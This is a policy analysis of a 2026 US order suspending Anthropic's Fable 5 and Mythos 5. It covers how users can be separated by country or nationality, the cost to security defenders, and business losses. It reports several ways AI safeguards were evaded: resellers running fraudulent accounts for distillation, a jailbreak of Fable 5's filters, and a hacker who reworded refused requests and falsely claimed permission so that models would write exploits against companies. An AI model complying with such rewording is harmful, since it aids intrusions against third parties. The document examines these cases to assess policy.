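| South Korean privacy measures | Personal Information Protection Commission | breach of Korean privacy law | talks first, in DeepSeek's case | Korean courts | people in South Korea |
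| US deletion order | Federal Trade Commission | unfair or deceptive practice | a complaint, then a settlement or hearing | federal courts | every copy the company controls |
| State frontier-AI laws | state authorities, chiefly attorneys general | missing or false reports; in California, a broken framework | a lawsuit | state courts | developers covered by the law; fines, no withdrawal |
| June 2026 order and September accord | nobody can compel withdrawal | none | none | none | participating companies |

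## Whether users can be separated by country or nationality

Italy's 2023 order protected people in Italy, and OpenAI complied by blocking visitors who appeared to connect from there. Lutnick's letter distinguished users by citizenship, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Whether an order applies can also depend on where a customer company is incorporated or which person inside that company uses the model.

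These facts often point to different countries. Suppose a French citizen works in Texas for a Delaware-registered company owned by a group in Shanghai. She shares her account with a colleague in Bangalore. A ban on Chinese-owned customers would shut her out, but a ban on use in China would not. A ban on foreign persons would shut out her colleague, and would shut her out too unless she has a green card.

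### Where a user is

Websites usually check a visitor's country by IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Several companies sell databases that match blocks of addresses to places. A website can use one to look up a visitor's country in a fraction of a second and refuse service based on the result, which engineers call geoblocking.

The databases usually identify a user's country correctly if the user isn't hiding their location. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 37,302 observations from 175 countries where they knew the true location. Each database put fewer than 1% in the wrong country. The databases were much less accurate within countries, with typical errors of about 200 kilometres on mobile networks, but a country block doesn't need that precision. The wrong-country results clustered in particular address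 ranges. For example, two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A rule that admitted only people in the United States would let those users in but exclude their neighbours on cable.

In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) used the speed of light to check databases that estimate which country an internet address is in. A signal in glass fibre travels about 204 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes two milliseconds there and back cannot have come from further away than that. If a database puts the address on another continent, the database is wrong. On 30 June 2026, the country estimates of four databases fitted the timings for 93.6% to 98.7% of addresses in the older IPv4 format, but only 80.7% to 89.0% in the newer IPv6 format. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database ranked first. Their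 sample also includes routers and the servers of large websites, so the percentages don't apply directly to home users. The method can only prove an estimate wrong, so some of the estimates that fitted may also be wrong.

Neither study measures what happens when someone wants to appear to be somewhere else. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that looked like VPNs, which relay a user's traffic through their own servers. A website then sees the server's location, which may be in another country, according to MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy*. Websites can block addresses they know to be VPNs. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) reports that this works very well for famous commercial services and less well for obscure ones, and that it sometimes flags legitimate users. VPN customers may not know where they appear to be. IPinfo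 (2025) found that 17 of 20 VPN providers sent traffic out of places other than those they advertised, so an American who picked an American server could be refused as a foreigner.

Residential proxies are harder to spot. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) describes services that relay traffic through home and mobile connections, sometimes using unwanted software or an app with a vague consent screen. A request from Beijing can then arrive through a home connection whose IP address databases correctly place in Ohio.

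Payment and phone details give a second clue. A card number identifies the issuing bank and a phone number begins with a country code, so they show where someone opened an account or bought a SIM card. But a German student in Boston may still pay with a German card, and a reseller can buy American prepaid cards and rent American numbers. Checking all three makes evasion more expensive, but someone with enough money can still get past them.

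AI companies already rely on checks like these. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Anthropic closed its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the best evidence of how such a block fails. It reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used commercial resellers, who spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms and replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

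Anthropic caught them by matching internet addresses and technical details of the requests, getting help from other companies that had seen the same actors and, in DeepSeek's case, finding accounts that shared payment methods. It spotted MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but that campaign came to more than 13 million exchanges. Late detection is tolerable if the aim is to limit misuse, but it is no defence to a rule that requires a licence before each release.

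A country block probably keeps out most casual users, but three companies with a commercial motive got past it. The military intelligence services named in the June letter have at least as much money and patience as those companies, so it may not keep them out either.

### What citizenship a user holds

No signal from a computer or phone shows its owner's citizenship, so a company needs documents to establish it. Anthropic already collects identity documents from some users. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that the company began asking for them in April 2026, from a small number of users whose activity suggested fraud or abuse. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs an original passport, driver's licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects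 and holds the images.

Anthropic designed this check to confirm who someone is, and a driver's licence is enough to pass. A licence would not be enough to comply with an export rule, because American states also issue licences to foreign students and workers. A passport shows citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a "foreign person" under export law, because the term excludes green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. Anthropic would also have had to ask millions of lawful residents for immigration papers.

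Commercial identity checks also often reject genuine users. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) had 3,991 people in the United States try five products with their own phones and their own genuine documents. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One of the five rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. The study did not measure how often the products accepted impostors.

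In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tested how often seven systems rejected genuine identity documents and how often they accepted fakes. The test covered only the step that decides whether a document is real. It used documents from Maryland and California and forgeries from the department's own investigative laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that the company's own system rejected 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD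 biometrics assessment*, the department had earlier recommended systems with error rates below 10%, and the federal standard on digital identity adopted that advice.

A check limited to modern passports could do better than these figures suggest, because most contain a chip that a phone can read, with a digital signature that is very hard to forge. But the chip only proves that the passport is genuine. Its owner can pass the check and then lend the account to somebody else.

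### Where a customer company belongs

Checking a company is easier, because governments keep registers of companies. To verify a business, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, and for identification from the person acting for it. This establishes that the company exists and where it is incorporated, but not who owns it.

Chinese groups used that gap by buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally closed it. Since September 2025 the company has refused any customer that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* adds that the rule extends to customers who reach Claude through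 a cloud service. An Anthropic executive estimated the effect on revenue to be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

An ownership rule works against a large group with published accounts. It is weaker against a chain of private holding companies in places without a public register of owners, and it does nothing about an account that a reseller opened under a false name. Staff also have to vet each business customer, but only once, with occasional updates, and an AI developer has far fewer business customers than users.

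Cloud regions can't separate users by country because they only determine where the servers are. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose which region, or group of data centres, handles their requests. If a maker offered a model only in American regions, a company in Frankfurt could still use it by sending its requests to Virginia, and the replies would be only slightly slower.

### Who types the prompt

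Even an American customer may have foreign staff. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, had employees in Canada, as Mayer Brown notes. Lutnick's letter applied to foreign employees using the model even if their employer was American.

Often no person is at the keyboard when a model receives a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that checking logins would not be enough, because businesses also reach models through internal tools, sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents. Some of that software moves to the newest model automatically. If a US citizen in Ohio sets an agent to review code overnight, and the agent posts its findings to a channel that colleagues in Poland read, Anthropic sees one American account making requests. An agent has no citizenship, so the user's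 nationality depends on who instructs the agent and who reads its results, both of which happen on the customer's side.

Only the customer can separate its users by nationality. Employers know their staff, control their logins, and can block a tool for one team while leaving it on for another. American employers must record on a federal form whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorised to work, although the Justice Department advises them to keep that form separate from export checks. Defence contractors have controlled foreign staff's access for decades, but a customer that had never thought of a chatbot as a controlled export would need weeks to set up similar controls.

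Even then, some of the model's answers would reach people abroad. R Street points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a model has 100 million users. The rule lets 30 million of them use it freely and the other 70 million only with a licence. The company's check is 99.9% accurate, meaning it gets one person in a thousand wrong in each group.

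| Accuracy of the check | Forbidden users admitted (of 70 million) | Permitted users refused (of 30 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| 90% | 7 million | 3 million |

Even 99.9% accuracy would leave 70,000 people with access that the rule forbids. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil fine of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and BIS can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. If each wrong admission counted as one violation, the fines could total $21 billion. Officials would probably not demand that much, but a company's lawyers can't count on leniency from a department that has just threatened penalties.

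The table is too pessimistic in one way, because most foreign users would show their real passport or give up. Only those with a forged or borrowed document could get through. If 1% of the 70 million, or 700,000 people, tried a forgery, the check would admit about 6,200 of them at the error rates Microblink reports. It would also turn away about 945,000 permitted users, at least on their first attempt. Any one of the 6,200 accounts might belong to a reseller with thousands of customers.

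Wrongly admitting a user breaks the law, which is more serious for the company than losing a little revenue and annoying a customer by wrongly refusing one. When the company has no check on country or nationality, the cheapest way to avoid every wrong admission is to refuse everyone.

Time pressure made that choice almost automatic on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, it had 90 minutes' notice, and the letter that followed took effect at once. Checking 100 million people in that time would mean more than 18,000 checks every second, with no time to review blurry photographs or hear appeals. If Anthropic had kept serving everybody while it built a check, it would have done so knowing that many of its users were foreign, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

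Anthropic complied by shutting out Americans too, so R Street's description of compliance as "completely impossible" is a little too strong. But Anthropic could not have complied that evening while still serving Americans.

If the order had covered only people outside the United States, Anthropic could probably have blocked them within hours, since it already blocked several countries. Some would have got in through VPNs. But Lutnick had also included foreign persons inside the country, and geoblocking cannot distinguish a citizen in Chicago from a visiting foreign researcher in the same building.

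### The list of 26 June

Two weeks later the government let some users back on the basis of their organisation, not their nationality. The exemption for Mythos 5 applied to listed organisations, including their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

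The exemption made access depend on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A Chinese citizen working at a listed bank could now use Mythos 5. An unlisted American firm with only American staff had to keep waiting, even though it had never needed a licence, because Anthropic restored access only for those on the list. This makes more sense if officials were worried about unknown users rather than foreign nationals, and were willing to trust known employers to supervise their staff.

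The arrangement suited Mythos 5 because Anthropic had released it only to a small number of Glasswing partners and could restore access one organisation at a time. Nobody had to build a new identity system, and negotiation took most of the two weeks.

As Axios quotes the letter, the exemption applies to "foreign national employees", which leaves it unclear whether contractors are covered, although many companies hire contractors for exactly this kind of security work. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed company could not count on keeping the model. Overseas partners still had no access when the controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it.

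The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, and a list of approved users probably could not have. The government can review a hundred institutions in two weeks, but it can't review every freelance programmer, school and small business that signs up with a credit card. Fable 5 became available again only when the government stopped requiring any separation of users by country or nationality.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as the exemption, also to a short list that the government had approved. The company described this as a short-term step towards wider release and, according to Axios, said that the government reviews were not sustainable. A list can therefore control who uses a model in the first weeks after its release, as well as when it returns from suspension. Tech Policy Press sees a general shift from controlling where a model's files are to controlling who may use it,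 which makes private companies gatekeepers. The events of June suggest that the companies share this role with the Commerce Department, which wrote the list.

### The cost to privacy and to foreign researchers

Anthropic's existing identity checks did not result from the June dispute. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the new policy to 8 June, four days before the letter, and says it applies only to consumer accounts. The policy took effect on 8 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that it lets Anthropic collect identity documents and templates of facial geometry. Illinois law protects such facial data. An Anthropic employee said the policy concerned a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to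 appeal. According to the Miami Herald, the company also said the policy had nothing to do with its newest models. The newspaper notes that the wording allows wider use, including "routine platform integrity checks".

Even this limited scheme drew complaints from users, as Biometric Update reported in *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. A nationality rule would extend verification from a few flagged accounts to everyone, because even Americans, whom the rule isn't meant to restrict, would have to prove their citizenship to avoid the restriction.

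People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and an identity check ties those conversations to a legal name. Anthropic promises not to train models on the identity documents and not to share them unless a valid legal process requires it. Most Americans have little reason to worry about that exception, but an asylum seeker or a student renewing a visa might reasonably hesitate to submit immigration papers to a company that also holds a year of their private questions, because the government deciding their case could obtain both.

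The risk would be lower if the checking company looked at the document, sent Anthropic a yes or a no, and deleted the images. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, the vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. But export law gives companies a reason to keep data. BIS expects exporters to keep records for five years, and a company that might have to prove its innocence will want to keep more evidence than a yes-or-no answer.

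The loss is more direct for foreign researchers. Between 12 and 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped to build, while their colleagues were training the new classifier. Universities would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. People on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so under a nationality rule many laboratories would have to give a research tool to some doctoral students but not others. Some laboratories would avoid the tool altogether. A university could apply for licences, but doctoral students can't pause their theses while BIS considers the application.

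Nationality is a very poor sign of risk, although officials can say it is not meaningless, because foreign intelligence services do recruit students and employees. Nearly everyone a nationality rule excludes is harmless, and the rule still admits any citizen willing to sell access. The employer's list of 26 June was better for foreign staff and probably safer, since the listed organisations could monitor how their people used the model.

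### What is feasible, and how fast

The times below are rough estimates for hosted models, based on the June events and on the checks that companies already run. The maker of an open-weight model could check people at the download page, but a single permitted user could then give copies of the files to anyone.

| Separation | Time needed | Where it fits | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
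| Block or admit whole countries | hours, if the maker already runs such blocks | any hosted model, including mass-market ones | users of VPNs, residential proxies and resellers |
| Admit a list of organisations | days, once someone has agreed the list | powerful models with few customers, such as Mythos 5 | people who misuse an employer's account |
| Exclude companies by ownership | days to weeks per customer | business accounts | firms with hidden owners, customers of resellers |
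| Control which employees use the model | weeks to months, by the customer | large employers with their own compliance staff | contractors, agents and colleagues who read the output |
| Admit only verified citizens and residents | months | mass-market models, if the order tolerates some errors | holders of forged documents, borrowers of accounts |

The last row depends more on the wording of the order than on technology. Banks have to check who their customers are, and regulators judge them largely on whether their system for doing so is reasonable, even though some criminals still open accounts. R Street is right that this banking law doesn't apply to AI companies, but Congress or BIS could borrow the approach. An order might require a country block, a passport check for the riskiest uses and prompt action against resellers, and treat a company that does all three as compliant even if someone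 gets past them. Anthropic could have put the country block in place on the night of 12 June and kept Fable 5 running for people in the United States.

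## What security defenders lose

The shutdown of 12 June cut off many of the people who use AI models to protect software. These defenders include company security teams, independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code. Within two days they had organised a public protest, arguing that the government had taken away their best tools just as attackers were getting better ones.

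### How defenders use a model

A defender searches code for weaknesses, such as a place where a program writes more data into memory than the space can hold. Many apparent weaknesses are harmless, so the defender confirms each one, often by writing a small attack that triggers it. The defender then writes a patch and runs the attack again to check that it fails. The patch protects users only once they install it.

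A model can help at every stage. Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, wrote in her Luta Security post that running this "find, fix, and test loop" is the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. It may save people the most time by confirming which flaws are real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, raised few false alarms. Epoch thinks this is partly because the model is so good at writing exploits, the ability that worried officials most. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so this ability also helps defenders.

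Defenders usually have limited time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Attackers can study the patch as soon as it appears and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* that the makers of Drupal, a system for running websites, patched a serious flaw on a Wednesday in May and attacks began that Friday. AI Village, a group of AI security researchers, states in *On Fable and Export Controls* that this interval has long been shrinking and that many independent developers now depend on AI coding agents to keep up.

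### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

Project Glasswing provides the best figures on what these models do for defenders. In about a month, its roughly 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

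On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Lutnick's letter arrived ten days after the announcement, so many of the new partners had probably barely started.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. But Anthropic had reported only 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

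The totals for all severities show how the queue grew. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures for reports and fixes from the project's public dashboard at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
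|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 217 |

The count of fixes is probably too low, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic warned in May that it was likely to miss such cases. By the end of November the company was reporting 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That still leaves about seven in eight reported flaws without a confirmed fix.

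Models find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described a backlog of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. People using all sorts of models were also sending them many poor reports. The October service sends findings that no human has checked to maintainers who opt in. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

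### The cost of a three-week pause

In much of this work, an earlier step can stop for a while without reducing output, because a backlog is already waiting at the slowest step. On 22 May, Anthropic could have stopped searching open-source code for three weeks and still had 827 serious, confirmed flaws to report.

The comparison works less well for a company that repairs its own code, because it doesn't have to wait for volunteers and can usually fix more flaws when it finds more. Models also do some of the repair work. Many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before release, so taking the model away would slow repairs, which are the bottleneck.

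But older models could do a lot of this work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, many times the number of open-source fixes recorded by then. The June order did not cover Opus 4.7.

Defenders' losses also varied. The order named Mythos 5 but not Mythos Preview, and at least two American partners, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older version, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete multi-step cyber operations, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, in figures Epoch collected. A partner that fell back to Preview therefore lost far less capability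 than one that fell back to Opus. The EU agency ENISA was worse off because it lost the place in Glasswing that Anthropic had offered it. The American organisations on the government's list regained Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Ordinary users of Fable 5 lost less help with openly security-related work than the protests suggested, because the classifiers had already been sending such requests to Opus 4.8. They did lose Fable 5's help with everyday programming, which includes much repair work that nobody labels as security. The boundary between the two kinds of work was blurry. In *How I Fixed Five API Vulnerabilities with One Prompt*, Maynard describes asking Anthropic's programming tool, set to Fable 5, to check a small web service for vulnerabilities and fix them, and it produced five fixes.

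Defenders therefore seem to lose little on average from a short pause, but an emergency during the pause could change that. A team facing something like the Drupal flaw has about two days, so a model that comes back on day 19 doesn't help. Delay is also becoming riskier as more models can find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason to cut the company's deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting on 1 January 2027. A 19-day pause would take up nearly two thirds of the new deadline, compared with about a fifth of the old one.

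### The open letter

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the protest letter, and AI Village helped draft it. The signatories addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatures that evening, and there were nearly 150 by 16 June. SC Media found at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives among the 126 signatories at the time of its count.

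The signatories began from the claim that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Epoch's review, published the day before the shutdown, supports the first part of this claim. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits and that Mythos 5 was modestly better still.

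Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Among 21 well-known organisations, newly catalogued serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, when Glasswing was under way. But the project included up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running it. On curl, which other AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further than Epoch in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

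The letter's next premise was that the jailbreak enabled only secure code review, which the signatories did not consider an offensive ability. This matches the public accounts of what Amazon demonstrated, but the premise covers only what Amazon did with the technique. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux, the operating system behind most servers, and ask it for every security bug. He also accepted that attackers can use a proof of concept as a blueprint.

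The signatories also argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private. On 2 June, Anthropic had similarly forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, the 19 days used up 5% to 10% of the time in which defenders would have the advantage. Officials could reply that a jailbreak might end the advantage altogether by giving attackers the same abilities months early.

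The letter's signatories concluded that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" for no good reason. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos.

The signatories don't strictly contradict themselves, since a model can be the best available and only slightly better than the next one. But they can't treat the gap as small when counting what attackers would gain and large when counting what defenders lost. If GPT-5.5 could do nearly everything Fable 5 could, defenders could have used GPT-5.5 for three weeks and lost very little.

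The letter's conclusion can still be right if the gap is larger in defenders' work than in attackers' work. Fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity save reviewers' time, which is defenders' scarcest resource. These improvements matter less to an attacker who needs only one working flaw. That difference favours defenders, but Epoch found the largest gap in writing exploits, which attackers need most. Stamos himself told Axios that only the two Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He may have been comparing them only with Fable 5, but the letter still understates the capabilities behind Fable 5's filters.

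### What attackers stood to gain

Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's filters would have the exploit-writing ability that Epoch measured, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had found a significant improvement in multi-step attack simulations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called on policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

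On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 a week later. The statement may have been out of date by then, but it gave officials another reason to take a reported bypass seriously.

The repair backlog also strengthens the government's case, because an attacker can use a new flaw the day they find it, while a defender needs about two weeks to get a serious one patched and then has to wait for users to install the patch. If everyone suddenly gets better at finding flaws, attackers benefit first. A broad jailbreak would have cancelled the head start that Glasswing gave defenders, but nobody has shown that "fix this code" was one. Officials were accepting a small, fairly certain harm to defenders to avoid a much larger harm of unknown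 probability. That can be sensible for a few days while someone runs the tests, but it is harder to defend for 19 days, given that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was easy to repeat.

Defenders could use other tools during the outage, and some of those tools were improving. On 22 June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme to secure open-source software. Attackers could also switch to other tools. Moussouris later wrote that Chinese users of Fable 5 "kept right at it" with GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

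### Open-weight substitutes

Tom Uren, who writes a security policy newsletter, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that freely downloadable models are already very useful for attacks and will keep improving. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

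Uren's best evidence is a case that the security firm OALABS Research reported in June. A hacker in Addis Ababa had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled, and had edited his CV on the server he attacked from. He gave the models vague instructions and let them find exposed services, write exploits and collect data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and insisted that he had permission. Uren thinks a downloadable model such as Qwen 3.6 could now give the hacker the same level of automation.

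This is strong evidence that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model, and that pulling Fable 5 would not have stopped this man. It is weaker evidence about the most advanced attacks. The independent evaluation that Uren cites found the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks but worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then moved furthest ahead in exploitation. So in June there was still a gap in the most advanced capabilities, and a restriction could have delayed attacks that depend on them.

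The value of that time depends on how defenders could use it. Six months is valuable if vetted companies can repair their software with Mythos while attackers lack access to it, which was the plan behind Glasswing. The June order delayed both attackers and defenders. Most Fable 5 users gained time but lost one of the tools they would have used during it.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Uren notes that skilled researchers are getting better at finding bugs with them. A security team could therefore keep a tested open-weight model ready for the first night of a recall, though the team should expect to spend more time checking the results.

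### The search for actual damage

Nearly six months after the shutdown, no organisation appears to have publicly blamed the loss of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for a specific delayed patch, halted audit or successful attack. The letter's signatories, AI Village and Moussouris all described harm to defenders in general terms, but none named software that stayed vulnerable because a model was unavailable.

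Some harm may have gone unreported. Companies rarely announce that they were slow to fix a flaw, and a team can't easily know which flaws a better model would have helped it find. But few teams could have built their routines around Fable 5 in three days.

The public Glasswing figures are too coarse to show how the outage affected repairs. They list 97 fixes by 22 May, 202 by 8 September and 217 by 2 November. Fixes averaged nearly seven a week in the first period, which included the outage, and about two a week in the second, when both models were available. Anthropic updates its records in irregular batches and misses some fixes, so the slowdown may not be real. But nothing in the figures suggests that access to the newest model determined how quickly people repaired open-source software. In its own count, VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic by November and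 knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Most short delays in fixing such flaws would have done no damage, though a single exploited flaw in a widely used program can do a lot.

The clearest lasting loss came from the stricter classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return. As Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, most of the organisations that need AI to help with defence will never qualify for Mythos, so they cannot avoid the classifier.

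Moussouris also worried about the example set for other developers. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broad they covered the information defenders exchange when they report flaws or respond to attacks, and it took years to win exemptions. She expected American AI companies to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid receiving a similar letter. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

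In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defenders who can prove who they are may now get more help than they had before June. A volunteer who never applies, or doesn't qualify, still gets the filtered model.

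## What businesses, individual users and other countries lose

Most of those who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June were programmers, companies and private subscribers who did not work in security. Many were outside the United States.

For a business, the loss starts with interrupted work. In *Why the US Just Pulled the Plug on Fable 5*, rickhigh describes being at a gym when alerts arrived that automated jobs were failing, before Anthropic had explained why. Such jobs can usually be rerun on another model, so the business often loses just an evening.

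Switching to the other model takes longer. A team has to rerun its tests, reword instructions it had tuned to the old model, and perhaps get the new one through its own security and legal reviews. The amount of work depends on how long the team has spent adapting to the model it lost. Most users of Fable 5 had little to redo, because they had been using something else the week before.

A business may also break promises to its own customers. If it sold them a feature that only the recalled model can run, it may owe refunds for a failure it did not cause. Yet its contract with the model's maker may well excuse the maker from liability for obeying a government order.

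Lost trust is the hardest of these losses to measure. A company that has seen a model withdrawn may pay for a second supplier, or keep new models away from important work for their first few months. It loses that money or time even if nobody withdraws another model.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, one customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington over its losses. Legion makes case-management and drafting tools for lawyers. According to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, the software can write pleadings, motions and discovery requests, which are demands for evidence from the other side.

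In the complaint, Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and called the model "integral" to building and running its platform. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government of exceeding three statutes: the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order. It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement while the case continued.

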